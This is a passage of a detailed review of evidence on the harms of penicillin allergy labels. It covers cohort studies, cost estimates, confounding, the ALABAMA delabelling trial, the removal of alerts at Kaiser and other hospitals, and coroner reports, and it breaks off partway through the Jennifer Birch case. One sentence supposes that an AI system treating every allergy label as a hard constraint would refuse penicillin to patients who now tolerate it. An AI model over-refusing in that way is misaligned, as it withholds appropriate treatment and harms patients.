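Macy and Contreras (2014), in *Health care use and serious infection prevalence associated with penicillin "allergy" in hospitalized patients*, studied people admitted to Kaiser hospitals in Southern California from 2010 to 2012. They matched each of 51,582 labelled patients to two without the label by age, sex, admission date and type of diagnosis. Over the following 20 months, the labelled patients spent an average of 0.59 more days in hospital, or about 10% more. They also had 23% more *C. difficile* infections than expected, 14% more MRSA infections and 30% more infections with vancomycin-resistant *Enterococcus* (VRE). Vancomycin is one of the main substitutes for penicillin.

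The matching did not include how ill the patients were overall or how many antibiotics they had taken before. Two people in the same diagnosis category can differ greatly in both.

In a US study of bacterial pneumonia that Healio (2022) reported, 69.2% of patients with a penicillin allergy label were admitted to hospital within 30 days of diagnosis, compared with 56.2% of patients without one. Respiratory failure affected 40.1% of labelled patients and 35.3% of the others, and 6.2% and 5.7% died, respectively. The largest gap is in hospital admission, which doctors often decide on at diagnosis, before any antibiotic has had time to fail. Some labelled patients may have needed admission because the remaining oral drugs did not suit them, but part of the gap probably reflects differences between the groups that existed before they fell ill.

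Many surgical patients receive a cephalosporin, usually cefazolin, shortly before the first incision, but a penicillin label often leads the team to use a different antibiotic. In Gilissen, Van De Sijpe and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Outcome Associated With Beta‐Lactam Allergy Labels in Hospitalized Patients in Belgium*, 66% of labelled surgical patients received clindamycin, compared with 2.4% of those without a label.

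A 2018 study by Blumenthal's group linked the label to more surgical site infections, as did later studies of shoulder replacement and spinal fusion. Two studies of gastrointestinal surgery found no such link. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Association between penicillin allergy labels and serious adverse events in hospitalized patients* and suggest that the difference may come from national policies on which antibiotics surgeons use. If so, the harm depends on the substitute a hospital chooses, and one hospital's infection rate is a poor guide to another's.

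### What the label costs

The best recent figures on antibiotic spending come from Israel. *Reported penicillin allergy in Israel* (Shapiro Ben David, Kantor and colleagues, 2025) used the records of a health insurer that covers about a quarter of the country to compare 96,675 labelled members with the same number of matched unlabelled members during 2022. Antibiotics cost an average of $8.91 per labelled member that year, $2.88 (48%) more than the $6.03 per unlabelled member.

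Labelled members' more frequent antibiotic purchases and the higher price of each purchase both contribute to that difference. They made 0.93 purchases a year against 0.80, at about $9.60 each against $7.50. The higher price follows directly from the choice of drug. The larger number of purchases might mean that first treatments failed more often, or only that labelled people go to the doctor more readily.

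The sums are much larger when researchers count hospital care. CINTESIS, a Portuguese health research centre, gives an undated estimate that removing false labels from hospital patients in Portugal would save 3,863 days in hospital and more than €1.5 million a year. The estimate assumes that nine in ten labels are false and that removing them would prevent the extra days. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 US study in which Macy estimated that testing saves $2,000 per patient per year. That is about 700 times the Israeli difference in antibiotic spending. Price differences between the US and Israel are far too small to explain this gap, so nearly all of the claimed saving must come from fewer visits and hospital days, which are also the outcomes for which confounding is hardest to rule out.

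Blumenthal and colleagues put the cost of an allergy evaluation at about $220 in 2016. Savings on drugs alone, at $2.88 a year, would take decades to repay that. The financial case for testing therefore depends on how much of the hospital difference is real.

### Studies that found little or no harm

*Long-Term Outcomes Associated With β-Lactam Allergies* (Gray, Kellum and colleagues, 2024) followed 20,092 adults for up to 12 years. All had attended a hospital in western Pennsylvania in 2007 or 2008 with sepsis, pneumonia or a urinary infection, and 4,211 had an allergy label for a beta-lactam, the class of antibiotics that includes penicillin. The group was very ill, and 61% died during the study. The label made almost no difference to the odds of death (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09). It also made no clear difference to the odds of *C. difficile* infection (1.04)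 or serious kidney injury (1.02). Resistant infections were again more common among labelled patients, with odds ratios of 1.44 for MRSA and 1.18 for VRE.

The mortality interval is consistent with a small increase in deaths. It includes the 8% increase that West and colleagues found, but not the 14% increase in an earlier British analysis that Gray and colleagues set out to check.

Gray and colleagues' result also depended on how they handled labels that changed. Their main analysis used each patient's first recorded status throughout, although 955 patients gained or lost a label during the study. When they let the status change, the odds ratio for death rose to 1.10, and the links with death and kidney injury both became statistically significant. They consider the question of mortality unsettled. The higher figure could well be misleading, because people near the end of life see more doctors,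 take more drugs and so have more chances to acquire a label, and because patients must live long enough to have a label removed.

Gilissen and colleagues studied 21,999 patients who received antibiotics for pneumonia, a kidney infection or one of several operations at a Belgian university hospital between 2010 and 2018. Of the patients with a beta-lactam allergy label, 59% received a beta-lactam, compared with 95% of the others. After adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and diagnosis, the researchers found no significant association between the label and death in hospital or within three months, length of stay or intensive care. They conclude that European hospitals should be wary of basing delabelling programmes on American results.

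The findings do not rule out harm from the alternative antibiotics. About six in ten labelled patients still received a beta-lactam, so many of them avoided the drugs suspected of causing harm. In an exploratory comparison within the labelled group, patients who received other drugs had higher three-month mortality, although sicker patients tend to receive more kinds of antibiotic. The study did not count MRSA or *C. difficile* infections, the harms for which other cohorts provide the best evidence.

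*Impact of Penicillin Allergy Label on Length of Stay and Mortality*, by Pérez-Encinas, Lorenzo-Martínez and colleagues, analysed 981,291 labelled admissions in Spain from 2006 to 2015. The labelled patients were older and had more illnesses recorded, yet after adjustment their odds of dying in hospital were 17% lower. Avoiding penicillin is not a plausible cause of such a large difference. A likelier explanation is that hospital staff less often list an old allergy for patients who die quickly or have graver diagnoses to record. Whatever the cause, bias in this kind of data can evidently be larger than the effect researchers are looking for.

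Zhang and colleagues pooled studies of hospital patients and reported that labelled patients had 1.06 times the risk of death, with an interval of 1.06 to 1.07. This figure is almost certainly an error. The Spanish study accounts for 981,291 of their 1.2 million participants, and they list its mortality ratio as 0.834. An average dominated by that study could not be 1.06 with such a narrow interval. The Spanish ratio for length of stay was 1.061, with an interval of 1.057 to 1.065, so it looks as if they used that ratio in place of the one for mortality.

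The mortality ratios that Zhang and colleagues list give a pooled average of about 0.85 when weighted by precision, leaving out a kidney transplant study as they did. Without the Spanish study, the average is about 1.08, and the US pneumonia cohort makes up nearly nine-tenths of the weight. Neither average is very reliable. Zhang and colleagues rate the evidence as low in certainty and found signs that studies with unwelcome results had gone unpublished.

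A second review of deaths among hospital patients is under way. Its protocol, *Outcomes in hospitalised patients with penicillin allergy* (Davis, Gill and colleagues, 2026), contains no results. The reviewers ask whether the harms found in the community reflect the illnesses that exposed people to penicillin in the first place. They also raise the opposite possibility, that an allergy flag improves care by drawing extra attention to a patient. They expect intensive care to offer a fairer comparison, because admission depends on the patient's condition and has little to do with an allergy label.

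### Are labelled patients sicker to begin with?

In several cohorts, labelled patients already differed from the others. In Belgium they were four years older on average and had more chronic illness. Gilissen and colleagues found a borderline link between the label and longer hospital stays, but it disappeared once they adjusted for these differences. In Pennsylvania the two groups had similar illness scores, but labelled patients had 12.5 recorded hospital encounters each, compared with 10.6 for the others.

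In the Israeli data, labelled members had slightly less diabetes, heart disease and cancer than their matches, yet they saw family doctors, dermatologists and ear, nose and throat specialists more often. Shapiro Ben David and colleagues doubt that the label caused the extra visits. People who readily consult doctors are more likely to report a rash and get a label, and also more likely to have almost any other diagnosis recorded. They probably have more swabs taken too, so doctors would find more of the MRSA they carry.

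Matching can balance the factors that researchers measure, and it does so very well in a large database. It does nothing reliable about the rest. The weakness is easy to see in Keum, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Penicillin allergy labels increase risks of MRSA colonization, surgical site infections, and mortality*, a study of US children. Keum and colleagues compared 125,792 labelled children with the same number of matched children and found large differences:

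| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA carriage | 1.6% | 0.6% | 2.57 |
| Surgical site infection | 0.7% | 0.2% | 3.09 |
| Death from any cause | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.78 |

The groups were almost identical on every matched factor, but the software allowed at most ten factors. Keum and colleagues matched on age, sex and a few conditions such as obesity, diabetes and heart defects, and not on hospital visits, operations or earlier antibiotics. The surgical infection rates cover all the children, including those who never had an operation, so labelled children would have more of these infections if they had more surgery.

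The way the study identified labels makes this more likely. Keum and colleagues searched for a diagnosis code for penicillin allergy, which only 1.3% of the children in the database had, but they cite a primary care estimate of 5.4% for the label itself. Most labelled children therefore probably had no code and were counted in the comparison group, while those with a code were probably the ones who went to hospital most often. In the large adult cohorts, the increase in deaths was 14% or less, and it is hard to see why drug choice would increase deaths by 78% in children.

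Matching patients on more factors does not solve the problem either. *History of penicillin allergy label is associated with adverse outcomes* (Seliger, Sahloff and Duggan, 2026) matched 1,579 pairs of people with HIV on 23 factors. Over three years, 2.3% of the labelled group developed *C. difficile* infection, compared with 1.1% of the unlabelled group. Substitute antibiotics could explain that difference. But the labelled group also had 57% more pneumonia, and patients generally get pneumonia before anyone chooses a drug to treat it, so the label probably did not cause most of that increase. Deaths were about equal, with a relative risk of 1.01, though the sample was too small to rule out an increase of up to 31%.

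### The link with post-COVID condition

*Association of Penicillin Allergy Label With Post‐COVID‐19 Condition and Subsequent Clinical Outcomes* (Chaichana, Man and colleagues, 2026) provides an unintended check on the field. It followed about 1.6 million British adults with a recorded COVID infection, of whom 36,350 had a penicillin label. Post-COVID condition meant either a diagnosis or at least one new symptom from a World Health Organization list, recorded between three months and a year after infection. The rate was 36.35 cases per 100 people a year in the labelled group and 26.48 in the unlabelled group, an excess of 37% that fell to 9% after adjustment.

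Chaichana and colleagues also report a risk difference of 10.8 percentage points, which does not fit that result. A 9% increase over the rate among patients without the label would add between two and three cases per 100 people a year.

Antibiotic choice is a poor explanation for the remaining 9%, because penicillin does not act on the virus. A substitute might work less well against a bacterial infection that follows COVID, or cause side effects that a doctor mistakes for lingering symptoms, but either would affect few people. Chaichana and colleagues suggest that resistant bacteria could lead to heart disease, and they found 10% more strokes, heart attacks and deaths in the labelled group, but they did not test whether antibiotics accounted for any of the increase. They acknowledge that health anxiety could confound the results. The link was similar in people with and without recorded anxiety,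 but many anxious people have no recorded diagnosis.

In epidemiology, a "negative control" is an outcome that the supposed cause should barely affect. If the label still predicts it after careful adjustment, the size of the association roughly indicates how much bias remains. Post-COVID condition is an imperfect negative control, but it suggests that bias alone can produce an excess of around 9%. Bias of that size could account for the 8% increase in deaths that West and colleagues report, but not for all of the 69% increase in MRSA.

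Another way to judge the risk is the E-value. It gives the minimum strength that an unmeasured factor would need, in its links with both the label and the outcome, to explain away a relative risk *RR*:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for the MRSA ratio of 1.69 is 2.8. To fully explain that association, a hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of a label and the chance of MRSA almost threefold, beyond everything in the adjusted model. The E-value is 1.8 for *C. difficile*, which had a ratio of 1.26. For death, at 1.08, it is only 1.4, which general frailty could easily reach. The fourfold increase in macrolide use has an E-value of nearly 8.

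A high E-value does not prove that an effect is real. The children's mortality ratio of 1.78 has an E-value of 3.0, but children who spend a lot of time in hospital may well differ from other children by more than that. Repeating an analysis in subgroups has a similar limit, because every version lacks the same unrecorded information. Gilissen and colleagues found that their results held for first admissions alone, which shows that repeat admissions were not distorting them but does not address that missing information.

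West and colleagues also state that the label was associated with 6 more deaths per 1,000 patients in a year. With a relative risk of 1.08, that would be true only if 7.5% of unlabelled adults died each year, but the rate among adults in England is about 1%. At that rate, an 8% increase means roughly one extra death per 1,000 labelled people a year, even if the label causes the entire increase.

### The label and the false label

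None of these studies tested patients for penicillin allergy, so their results describe everyone with a label, including people who really are allergic. Truly allergic patients face the same risks from substitute antibiotics, but delabelling could not remove those risks. If nine in ten labels are false and doctors respond to all labels alike, about nine-tenths of the harm from substitutes is avoidable.

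The British cohort may have had a higher share of true allergies than labelled patients on a typical ward, because its labels were new and nearly all were linked to a specific prescription. Many labels on a ward are decades old. Even so, doctors had recorded a quarter of the cohort's reactions as intolerances or adverse effects rather than allergies.

Doctors sometimes prescribe penicillin despite a label. Before choosing their sample, Shapiro Ben David and colleagues removed 43,293 people, 30% of everyone with a label, because they had bought penicillin since the label was recorded. Most had probably tolerated it, and in many cases the prescribing doctor must have known about the label. The British patients also kept receiving some penicillin, and most of the Belgian patients received some beta-lactam. These studies therefore measure the harms of labels that prescribers sometimes overrode.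 An AI system that treated every label as a hard constraint would also refuse the drug to the patients who now get it, so its over-refusals could do more harm per labelled patient than the cohorts suggest.

To measure the effect of a false label directly, researchers would have to compare people who turn out to be tolerant with similar people who keep the label. But patients who get tested differ from those who don't. In *Evaluation of a Pharmacist-Led Penicillin Allergy Assessment Program and Allergy Delabeling*, pharmacists assessed only 273 of 11,581 labelled patients. Half of those assessed were women, compared with 65% of the rest, and a model based on patients' characteristics predicted who would be assessed, with an area under the curve of 0.90. Any comparison between tested and untested patients, including the one behind the $2,000 saving, has to correct for selection this strong.

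Comparing labelled patients by the drug they received gives somewhat better evidence about the cause. *Improving antimicrobial stewardship with penicillin allergy testing* describes a cohort in which patients with a beta-lactam label who did not receive the preferred beta-lactam had more adverse events, including readmission, *C. difficile*, drug reactions and kidney injury, than patients without a label. We would expect this if the choice of drug causes the harm, although doctors may have been more willing to withhold the preferred drug from patients with worse histories. The same review notes that it was not yet known whether delabelling reverses the complications. Only random assignment, or a rule change that affects patients regardless of their health, can show whether it does.

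### Outcomes ranked by strength of evidence

The ranking below runs from strongest to weakest, based mainly on whether independent cohorts agree, whether drug choice could plausibly cause the outcome, and whether the association is too large for the likely confounding to explain.

| Outcome | Findings in labelled adults | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of antibiotic | About 4 times the macrolide use and 4 to 6 times the clindamycin use in the British and Israeli cohorts | Every cohort agrees, and the label is the stated reason for the change |
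| 2. Antibiotic cost | $2.88 more per person in Israel in 2022 | Follows largely from drug choice, but the sum is small and varies with local prices |
| 3. MRSA | 14% to 90% more | Same direction in four large adult cohorts; extra testing may explain part of it |
| 4. VRE | 18% to 30% more | Two US cohorts agree, both of hospital patients |
| 5. *C. difficile* | 23% to 26% more in two large cohorts, no clear increase in two others | Plausible route, inconsistent results |
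| 6. Surgical site infection | More after some operations, no link in gastrointestinal surgery | Depends on the operation and the substitute |
| 7. Hospital admissions and length of stay | 0.59 more days in California, no difference in Belgium | Strongly affected by prior illness and readiness to seek care |
| 8. Death | From 17% lower odds in Spain to a 14% higher risk in Britain | Cohorts disagree on the direction, and the increases are no larger than the likely bias |

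## Trials and natural experiments: what happens when the label or the warning is removed

To give beta-lactams to more patients with penicillin allergy labels, a health service can remove false labels (delabelling) or relax the software rule that acts on them. Researchers have tested both approaches. In the best of these studies, who was affected depended on random assignment or a management decision, not on the patient's health.

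### A randomised trial of delabelling

*Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients* (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the ALABAMA trial, which ran from 2019 to 2023 and randomly assigned 823 adults from 51 English general practices to an allergy assessment or to usual care. All had a penicillin allergy label and a recent antibiotic prescription, usually within the past two years. General practitioners (GPs) screened out anyone whose history suggested anaphylaxis or a serious skin reaction.

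ALABAMA tested a package of measures, of which the allergy test was only one part. Staff at a hospital clinic used each patient's history to decide whether to begin with a skin test or go straight to an oral challenge. After the supervised dose, patients took the drug at home for three days. If they tolerated it, the clinic sent the GP an electronic task to mark the allergy entry as an error, which also switched off the prescribing alert. A pop-up reminded the GP of the negative result at the next antibiotic prescription, and the patient received a booklet explaining it.

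The analysis included 401 people in the assessment group and 410 in usual care. Clinics tested 365 of the 401, and 30 (8%) tested positive. A year after random assignment, 321 of the 335 who tested negative had lost their labels, which was 80% of the assessment group. GPs removed only two labels in the usual-care group.

| Over one year | Assessment | Usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
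| Penicillin for a condition where it is the first choice | 72 (18%) | 14 (3%) | 5.27 (3.03–9.18) |
| Any penicillin | 91 (23%) | 18 (4%) | 5.17 (3.19–8.39) |
| Any other antibiotic | 112 (28%) | 174 (42%) | 0.65 (0.54–0.79) |
| Any antibiotic | 163 (41%) | 183 (45%) | 0.90 (0.77–1.05) |
| Treatment failure | 125 (31%) | 133 (32%) | 0.96 (0.79–1.17) |
| Death | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) | 1.02 (0.21–5.04) |

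The first row shows the trial's main outcome. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, so clinics had to assess about seven people for one more to receive a first-choice penicillin within the year. Most participants needed no antibiotic. Among those who did, 56% of the assessment group and 10% of the usual-care group received a penicillin at least once.

The effect on total antibiotic use is less certain. About the same share of each group received an antibiotic, but among those who did, the assessment group averaged 2.3 prescriptions and the usual care group 2.7, a 17% reduction after adjustment. The assessment group's total dose was also lower, though the number of days on treatment was not clearly different. Sandoe and colleagues suggest that patients in usual care may have needed extra courses because the substitutes failed or were poorly tolerated. This comparison excludes everyone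 who took no antibiotic, so random assignment protects it less well against bias, and the investigators did not correct for testing many outcomes.

In the 28 days after testing, 73 people (20%) reported 83 adverse events. The only severe event the investigators linked to the test was a case of acid reflux. Over the year, serious adverse events occurred in 7% of people who went through the assessment and 8% of those who did not, and none of the deaths was related to the assessment.

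### Why ALABAMA measured prescribing

The researchers first proposed prescribing as the trial's main outcome, but their funder wanted a health outcome, which required a much larger trial. The original main outcome was therefore treatment failure, defined as a patient returning within 28 days of an antibiotic prescription with new, worse or unresolved symptoms. COVID-19 then slowed recruitment. In July 2023, three months before recruitment ended, the team changed the main outcome back to prescribing with the funder's approval.

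The investigators are unlikely to have made the late change of outcome to get a result they liked, because they did not know the emerging results and ran no interim analysis. The more serious problem is that the change left the trial too small to determine the effect on health. The interval for treatment failure runs from 21% fewer failures to 17% more.

The measure of treatment failure may also be poor. Treatment can fail only in someone who has taken an antibiotic, which 163 people did in one group and 183 in the other. The reported failures would then be 77% and 73% of those treated. Antibiotics for common infections fail far less often than that, so the measure probably counted many patients who came back for other reasons, which would hide a real difference between the drugs.

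Serious infections were too rare to compare. One person in the assessment group and two in usual care had MRSA, and the only *C. difficile* infection was in usual care. Participants were fairly healthy, with an average age of 55, and 97% were White. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom* also notes that specialist allergists closely supervised the trial, so a service run by GPs alone might not do as well.

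In a randomised pilot trial, Rose, Holmes and colleagues (2023, *Oral challenge vs routine care to assess low-risk penicillin allergy*) compared an oral challenge with routine care in 80 critically ill patients with low-risk labels. Sandoe and colleagues report that the odds of receiving a penicillin afterwards were 4.33 times as high in the challenge group, with an interval from 1.27 to 14.78.

### Kaiser deletes a warning

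In December 2017, the health provider Kaiser Permanente removed a warning in its Southern California record system against prescribing cephalosporins to patients with a penicillin allergy label. The region's doctors had concluded that the evidence no longer supported the warning. Kaiser's Northern California region kept it. Nobody tested the patients or edited their records, so this is the closest available evidence on what happens when an organisation deletes an overcautious software rule.

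*Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) compared the year before the change with the year after it in both regions, using data on 4.2 million patients and 10.7 million courses of antibiotics. The table shows the percentage of those courses that were cephalosporins.

| | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, labelled (warning removed) | 17.9 | 27.0 | +9.1 |
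| South, unlabelled | 25.8 | 26.4 | +0.6 |
| North, labelled (warning kept) | 15.3 | 16.2 | +0.9 |
| North, unlabelled | 23.7 | 24.4 | +0.7 |

Cephalosporin use was rising slightly everywhere, so the 9.1 points include some change that would have happened anyway. The unlabelled patients in the south show the regional trend, and the two northern groups show whether prescribing for labelled patients was changing for some other reason:

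effect of removal = (9.1 − 0.6) − (0.9 − 0.7) = 8.3 percentage points

After adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity, Macy and colleagues estimated a 47% increase in the odds (95% interval 38% to 56%). To produce this result, a confounder would have to affect only labelled patients in the south, at about the time of the change.

Labelled patients in the south also received fewer of the drugs most associated with harm. Clindamycin fell from 13.7% to 11.4% of their courses and quinolones from 12.8% to 10.5%, with little change in the north. Penicillins stayed at about 2%, against 29.5% for unlabelled patients, because Kaiser had changed only the rule for cephalosporins.

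Prescribers often overrode the warning while it was active, as the starting figure of 17.9% shows. A hard constraint would have kept that figure at zero, so removing a hard constraint would probably change more prescriptions than removing the warning did.

For health outcomes, the ratios below compare the change among labelled patients in the south with the changes in the other three groups. A ratio of 1 means removing the warning made no difference.

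| Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| New antibiotic allergy recorded within 30 days | 1.02 (0.93–1.12) |
| Switch to another class of antibiotic within 30 days | 1.02 (0.99–1.05) |
| Death | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
| Days in hospital | 1.04 (0.99–1.10) |
| *C. difficile* infection | 1.02 (0.84–1.22) |
| MRSA infection | 0.87 (0.75–1.00) |
| VRE infection | 0.82 (0.55–1.22) |

Doctors also checked the charts of labelled patients who might have had anaphylaxis after a cephalosporin, and the study found no significant difference in the rate of anaphylaxis. This is good evidence that removing the warning was safe, but it doesn't show that every labelled patient can safely take a cephalosporin, because prescribers could still see the allergy entry and choose another drug for someone with an alarming history.

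No outcome improved significantly, although MRSA came close. One reason is that most prescriptions stayed the same. The drug risks from the British general practice cohort, about 3 for clindamycin and 1.7 for fluoroquinolones, give a rough idea of how much *C. difficile* should have fallen. If every other antibiotic has a risk of 1, the average risk per course for labelled patients in the south was

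before: 1 + (0.137 × 2) + (0.128 × 0.7) = 1.36

after: 1 + (0.114 × 2) + (0.105 × 0.7) = 1.30

The expected benefit is a fall of about 5%, and probably less in practice, because cephalosporins carry some risk of their own. The study's interval runs from a 16% fall to a 22% rise, so even with 4 million patients it could not have detected a benefit that small.

### Other hospitals that silenced the alert

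Several American hospitals have since turned off similar alerts, and the effect on prescribing has varied widely. Miller, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Impact of Penicillin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert Removal on Antibiotic Prescribing* that cephalosporins rose from 27.8% to 37.8% of antibiotic orders for labelled patients at Montefiore Medical Center in New York. Russell, Krekel and colleagues (2023) report in *Suppressing the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert* that the share rose from 27.7% to 33.2% at two St. Louis hospitals, which turned off the alert only for non-serious reactions.

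Results vary more for cefazolin before surgery. Durkin, Nordman and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing*, studied six hospitals in the same St. Louis network. Cefazolin use among labelled patients rose from 33% to 39%, and they found no significant change in the trend in their main analysis. They cite a larger increase, from 50% to 74%, at Nebraska Medicine, the system studied by Bogus, McGinnis and colleagues (2023) in *Perioperative cefazolin prescribing rates following suppression of alerts for non-IgE-mediated penicillin allergies*.

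Hospitals that also changed what surgeons see when they order a drug have reached higher levels of cefazolin use. In *Implementing an Evidence-Based Guideline to Improve Perioperative Antimicrobial Prophylaxis Quality*, a large US health system revised its allergy flags, surgical order sets and guidance together, and cefazolin use among labelled patients rose from 63.4% to 89.1%. In *Optimizing use of Cefazolin for Surgical Prophylaxis in Patients with Penicillin Allergy* (Binkley, Fadugba and colleagues, 2026), use rose from 63% to 75% after a Pennsylvania team reworded an order set, and to 80% after the team sent clinicians figures comparing them with their peers. One explanation is that surgeons can see which drug to use in a reworded order set, while silencing an alert only removes a discouragement. That can't be the full explanation, because the St. Louis network also trained its staff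 and still saw little change.

Allergic reactions were rare in these studies. At Montefiore, 4,388 labelled patients received 24,643 doses of cephalosporins after the change, and staff reported one reaction, which was mild. In St. Louis, clinicians recorded a new serious allergy after 5 of 14,999 cephalosporin orders, across the periods before and after the change combined. Both figures depend on someone noticing and recording a reaction.

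In July 2023, a medical centre in Rochester, New York removed its cephalosporin alert for all penicillin allergy labels, including those for anaphylaxis. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* compared patients with higher-risk labels, 118 from before the change and 117 from after it. About two-thirds of the records listed anaphylaxis. Cephalosporin use rose from 27% to 67%, partly because the study included only patients for whom a cephalosporin was a first-choice drug. The centre had also updated its guidelines and trained staff, so removing the alert was not the only cause.

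None of the 110 or so Rochester patients who received a cephalosporin had a documented allergic reaction. With so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%. Treatment failed in seven patients before the change and six after it.

Only Durkin and colleagues mainly set out to test whether silencing an alert prevents surgical infections, and they found no sign that it does. The infection rate among labelled patients went from 2.9% to 4.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study included only about 930 labelled patients, so the difference comes to roughly five infections. Nearly a third of all the operations were on the colon or rectum. Infections after these operations often start from a leak where the bowel was rejoined, and a different antibiotic may do little to prevent them.

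### Delabelling by pharmacists and ward staff

Changing the alert leaves the false label in place. The St. Louis hospitals also tried to improve the labels, with a prompt for prescribers to clarify any penicillin allergy recorded as "unknown" or "other". The prompt appeared 1,324 times and led to an update in 4.2% of cases. Delabelling programmes instead make a particular person responsible for the record, often a pharmacist, because there are too few allergists to test everyone.

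*Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* (Nürnberg, Denkinger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 hospital studies, most of them small and single-centre. Staff delabelled 5,017 of 6,269 patients, or 80%. An ordinary hospital should expect a much lower rate, because the total excludes many patients whom staff judged unsuitable or never approached. Some studies also counted any update to the allergy entry, or a switch to a beta-lactam, as a success.

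*Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital* describes a 2024 pilot in Heidelberg in which pharmacists on four wards assessed allergies as part of their normal medication checks. Of 162 labelled patients at low or moderate risk, 54 (33%) lost the label, 34 of them on their history alone. Another 21 had an oral challenge, and one developed a mild rash. Staff shortages and short hospital stays were the main obstacles, and some doctors were sceptical at first. The pilot shows that delabelling is feasible in routine care, but without a comparison group it can't show that delabelling changes treatment.

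The Heidelberg team also asked family doctors about the delabelled patients eight months later, but only 13 replied. Ten of the 13 patients had no penicillin allergy in the family doctor's record, but for nine of them the doctor had never known about the label. Three patients had since been prescribed a penicillin, and one reported mild swelling.

Powell, Hearsey and colleagues (2026) trained doctors, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at a hospital in Cornwall to identify and delabel low-risk patients (*Outcomes of a penicillin allergy de-labelling implementation intervention in a UK hospital*). Label removals rose from 18 a month before the programme to 43 a month during it, then fell to 29 a month over the next eight months. The work depended heavily on two specialist pharmacists, who accounted for 126 of the 186 patients delabelled. The change often didn't reach patients' GP records.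 Of the 138 patients who had the label in their GP record, the hospital told the GP about 94, and practices updated 42 of those records.

The Cornwall programme made no clear difference to antibiotic use. After assessment, 57% of delabelled patients and 62% of the others received a drug from the "Watch" group, the World Health Organization's category for antibiotics with a higher potential for resistance. This conflicts with ALABAMA less than it seems to, because the two sets of patients already differed before the assessment and the study covered antibiotic use only until they left hospital. The WHO categories also miss some relevant changes. For example, a switch from clindamycin to amoxicillin would not show up, because both are in the preferred "Access" group.

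Other programmes do report better prescribing. *Pharmacist-led penicillin allergy interventions and delabeling outcomes* (Mandacı, Kara and Metan, 2026) covers 15 studies with a comparison group, 13 of them from the United States. In one emergency department, the share of patients who received a guideline-recommended antibiotic rose from 45% to 58%. In another hospital, 57% of patients switched to a beta-lactam, compared with 22% of the controls. Mandacı and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies. Many of the studies compare one period with an earlier one, so other changes in the hospital could have contributed to the improvement.

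Duke University Hospital's programme shows how misleading before-and-after comparisons can be. Pharmacists began taking structured allergy histories in 2015 and added skin tests in November 2016. In *Evaluation of a Pharmacist-Led Penicillin Allergy Assessment Program and Allergy Delabeling*, the first analysis linked skin testing to a steep downward trend in hospital-acquired *C. difficile*, with a rate ratio of 0.61. But infections had been unusually high from October to December 2016, just as testing began, and rates tend to fall after a peak whatever a hospital does. Without those three months, the ratio was 0.96, a much smaller effect but still statistically significant.

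Even that may overstate the tests' effect, because pharmacists performed only about four a month and the hospital was also working to reduce *C. difficile* in other ways. The researchers also compared 272 assessed patients with 819 similar unassessed patients. The assessed patients had much higher odds of leaving hospital on a beta-lactam. They also had lower rates of death (hazard ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.07) and *C. difficile* infection (0.53, interval 0.18 to 1.55), but both differences could be due to chance.

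Hospital studies may also end too soon to capture the benefit of delabelling, which comes only when the patient next needs an antibiotic. At a US veterans' hospital described in *Rising to the Challenge*, 25 of 53 delabelled patients later received a penicillin. Short follow-up can also miss late reactions. In *PEN-DEL*, a programme for older inpatients, one of 24 delabelled patients developed chest tightness and a cough after seven days, followed by an extensive itchy rash. Staff restored the label.

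### How large a trial would need to be

None of these studies has convincingly shown that removing a label or a warning prevents resistant infections or deaths. The main obstacle is size. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

In the British general practice cohort, labelled people had 115 *C. difficile* cases per 100,000 each year, 27 more than people without the label. If delabelling prevented all 27, a one-year trial would need about 218,000 people in each group to detect the effect. For MRSA, where the excess was 49 cases per 100,000, it would need about 59,000. ALABAMA had about 400 in each group, so its results provide almost no evidence about whether delabelling prevents these infections.

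A trial in people at higher risk could be much smaller. If delabelling removed the whole difference in *C. difficile* seen in the cohort of people with HIV (2.3% against 1.1% over three years), about 1,800 people in each group would be enough. True allergies and confounding would raise that number, but a national research funder could pay for a trial of roughly that size.

*International Network of Antibiotic Allergy Nations (iNAAN)* describes a large observational study, already under way, that follows hospital patients in several countries after an allergy assessment and measures their later prescriptions and health outcomes. The study uses target trial emulation, in which researchers define the trial they would ideally run and then analyse ordinary patient data according to its rules. This avoids some common errors, such as counting only patients who lived long enough to be tested. But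 clinicians and patients still decide who takes the test, so some confounding could remain.

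## Death reports and incident data: harm from both errors

A coroner's report can show how one person came to harm, while trials and cohort studies compare groups of patients. In England and Wales, a coroner whose inquest reveals a risk of further deaths must report it to an organisation that could reduce the risk. The organisation then has 56 days to reply. Three recent reports involve penicillin allergy records, and a national safety alert describes a fourth patient.

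### Penicillin withheld: Jennifer Birch and Oriel Vasey

Jennifer Birch, aged 27, had an elective procedure in Nottingham on 8 April 2025. The recommended antibiotic was flucloxacillin, a penicillin, but her records listed a penicillin allergy, described as a rash when she was a baby. Staff gave her intravenous teicoplanin instead. She had an anaphylactic reaction to it, suffered a brain injury from lack of oxygen and died three days later.

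In *Jennifer Birch* (2026), coroner Laurinda Bower called the use of teicoplanin "entirely appropriate" given the allergy warning. Staff did not put out the emergency call that local guidance required during the reaction, but Bower could not determine whether this contributed to the death.

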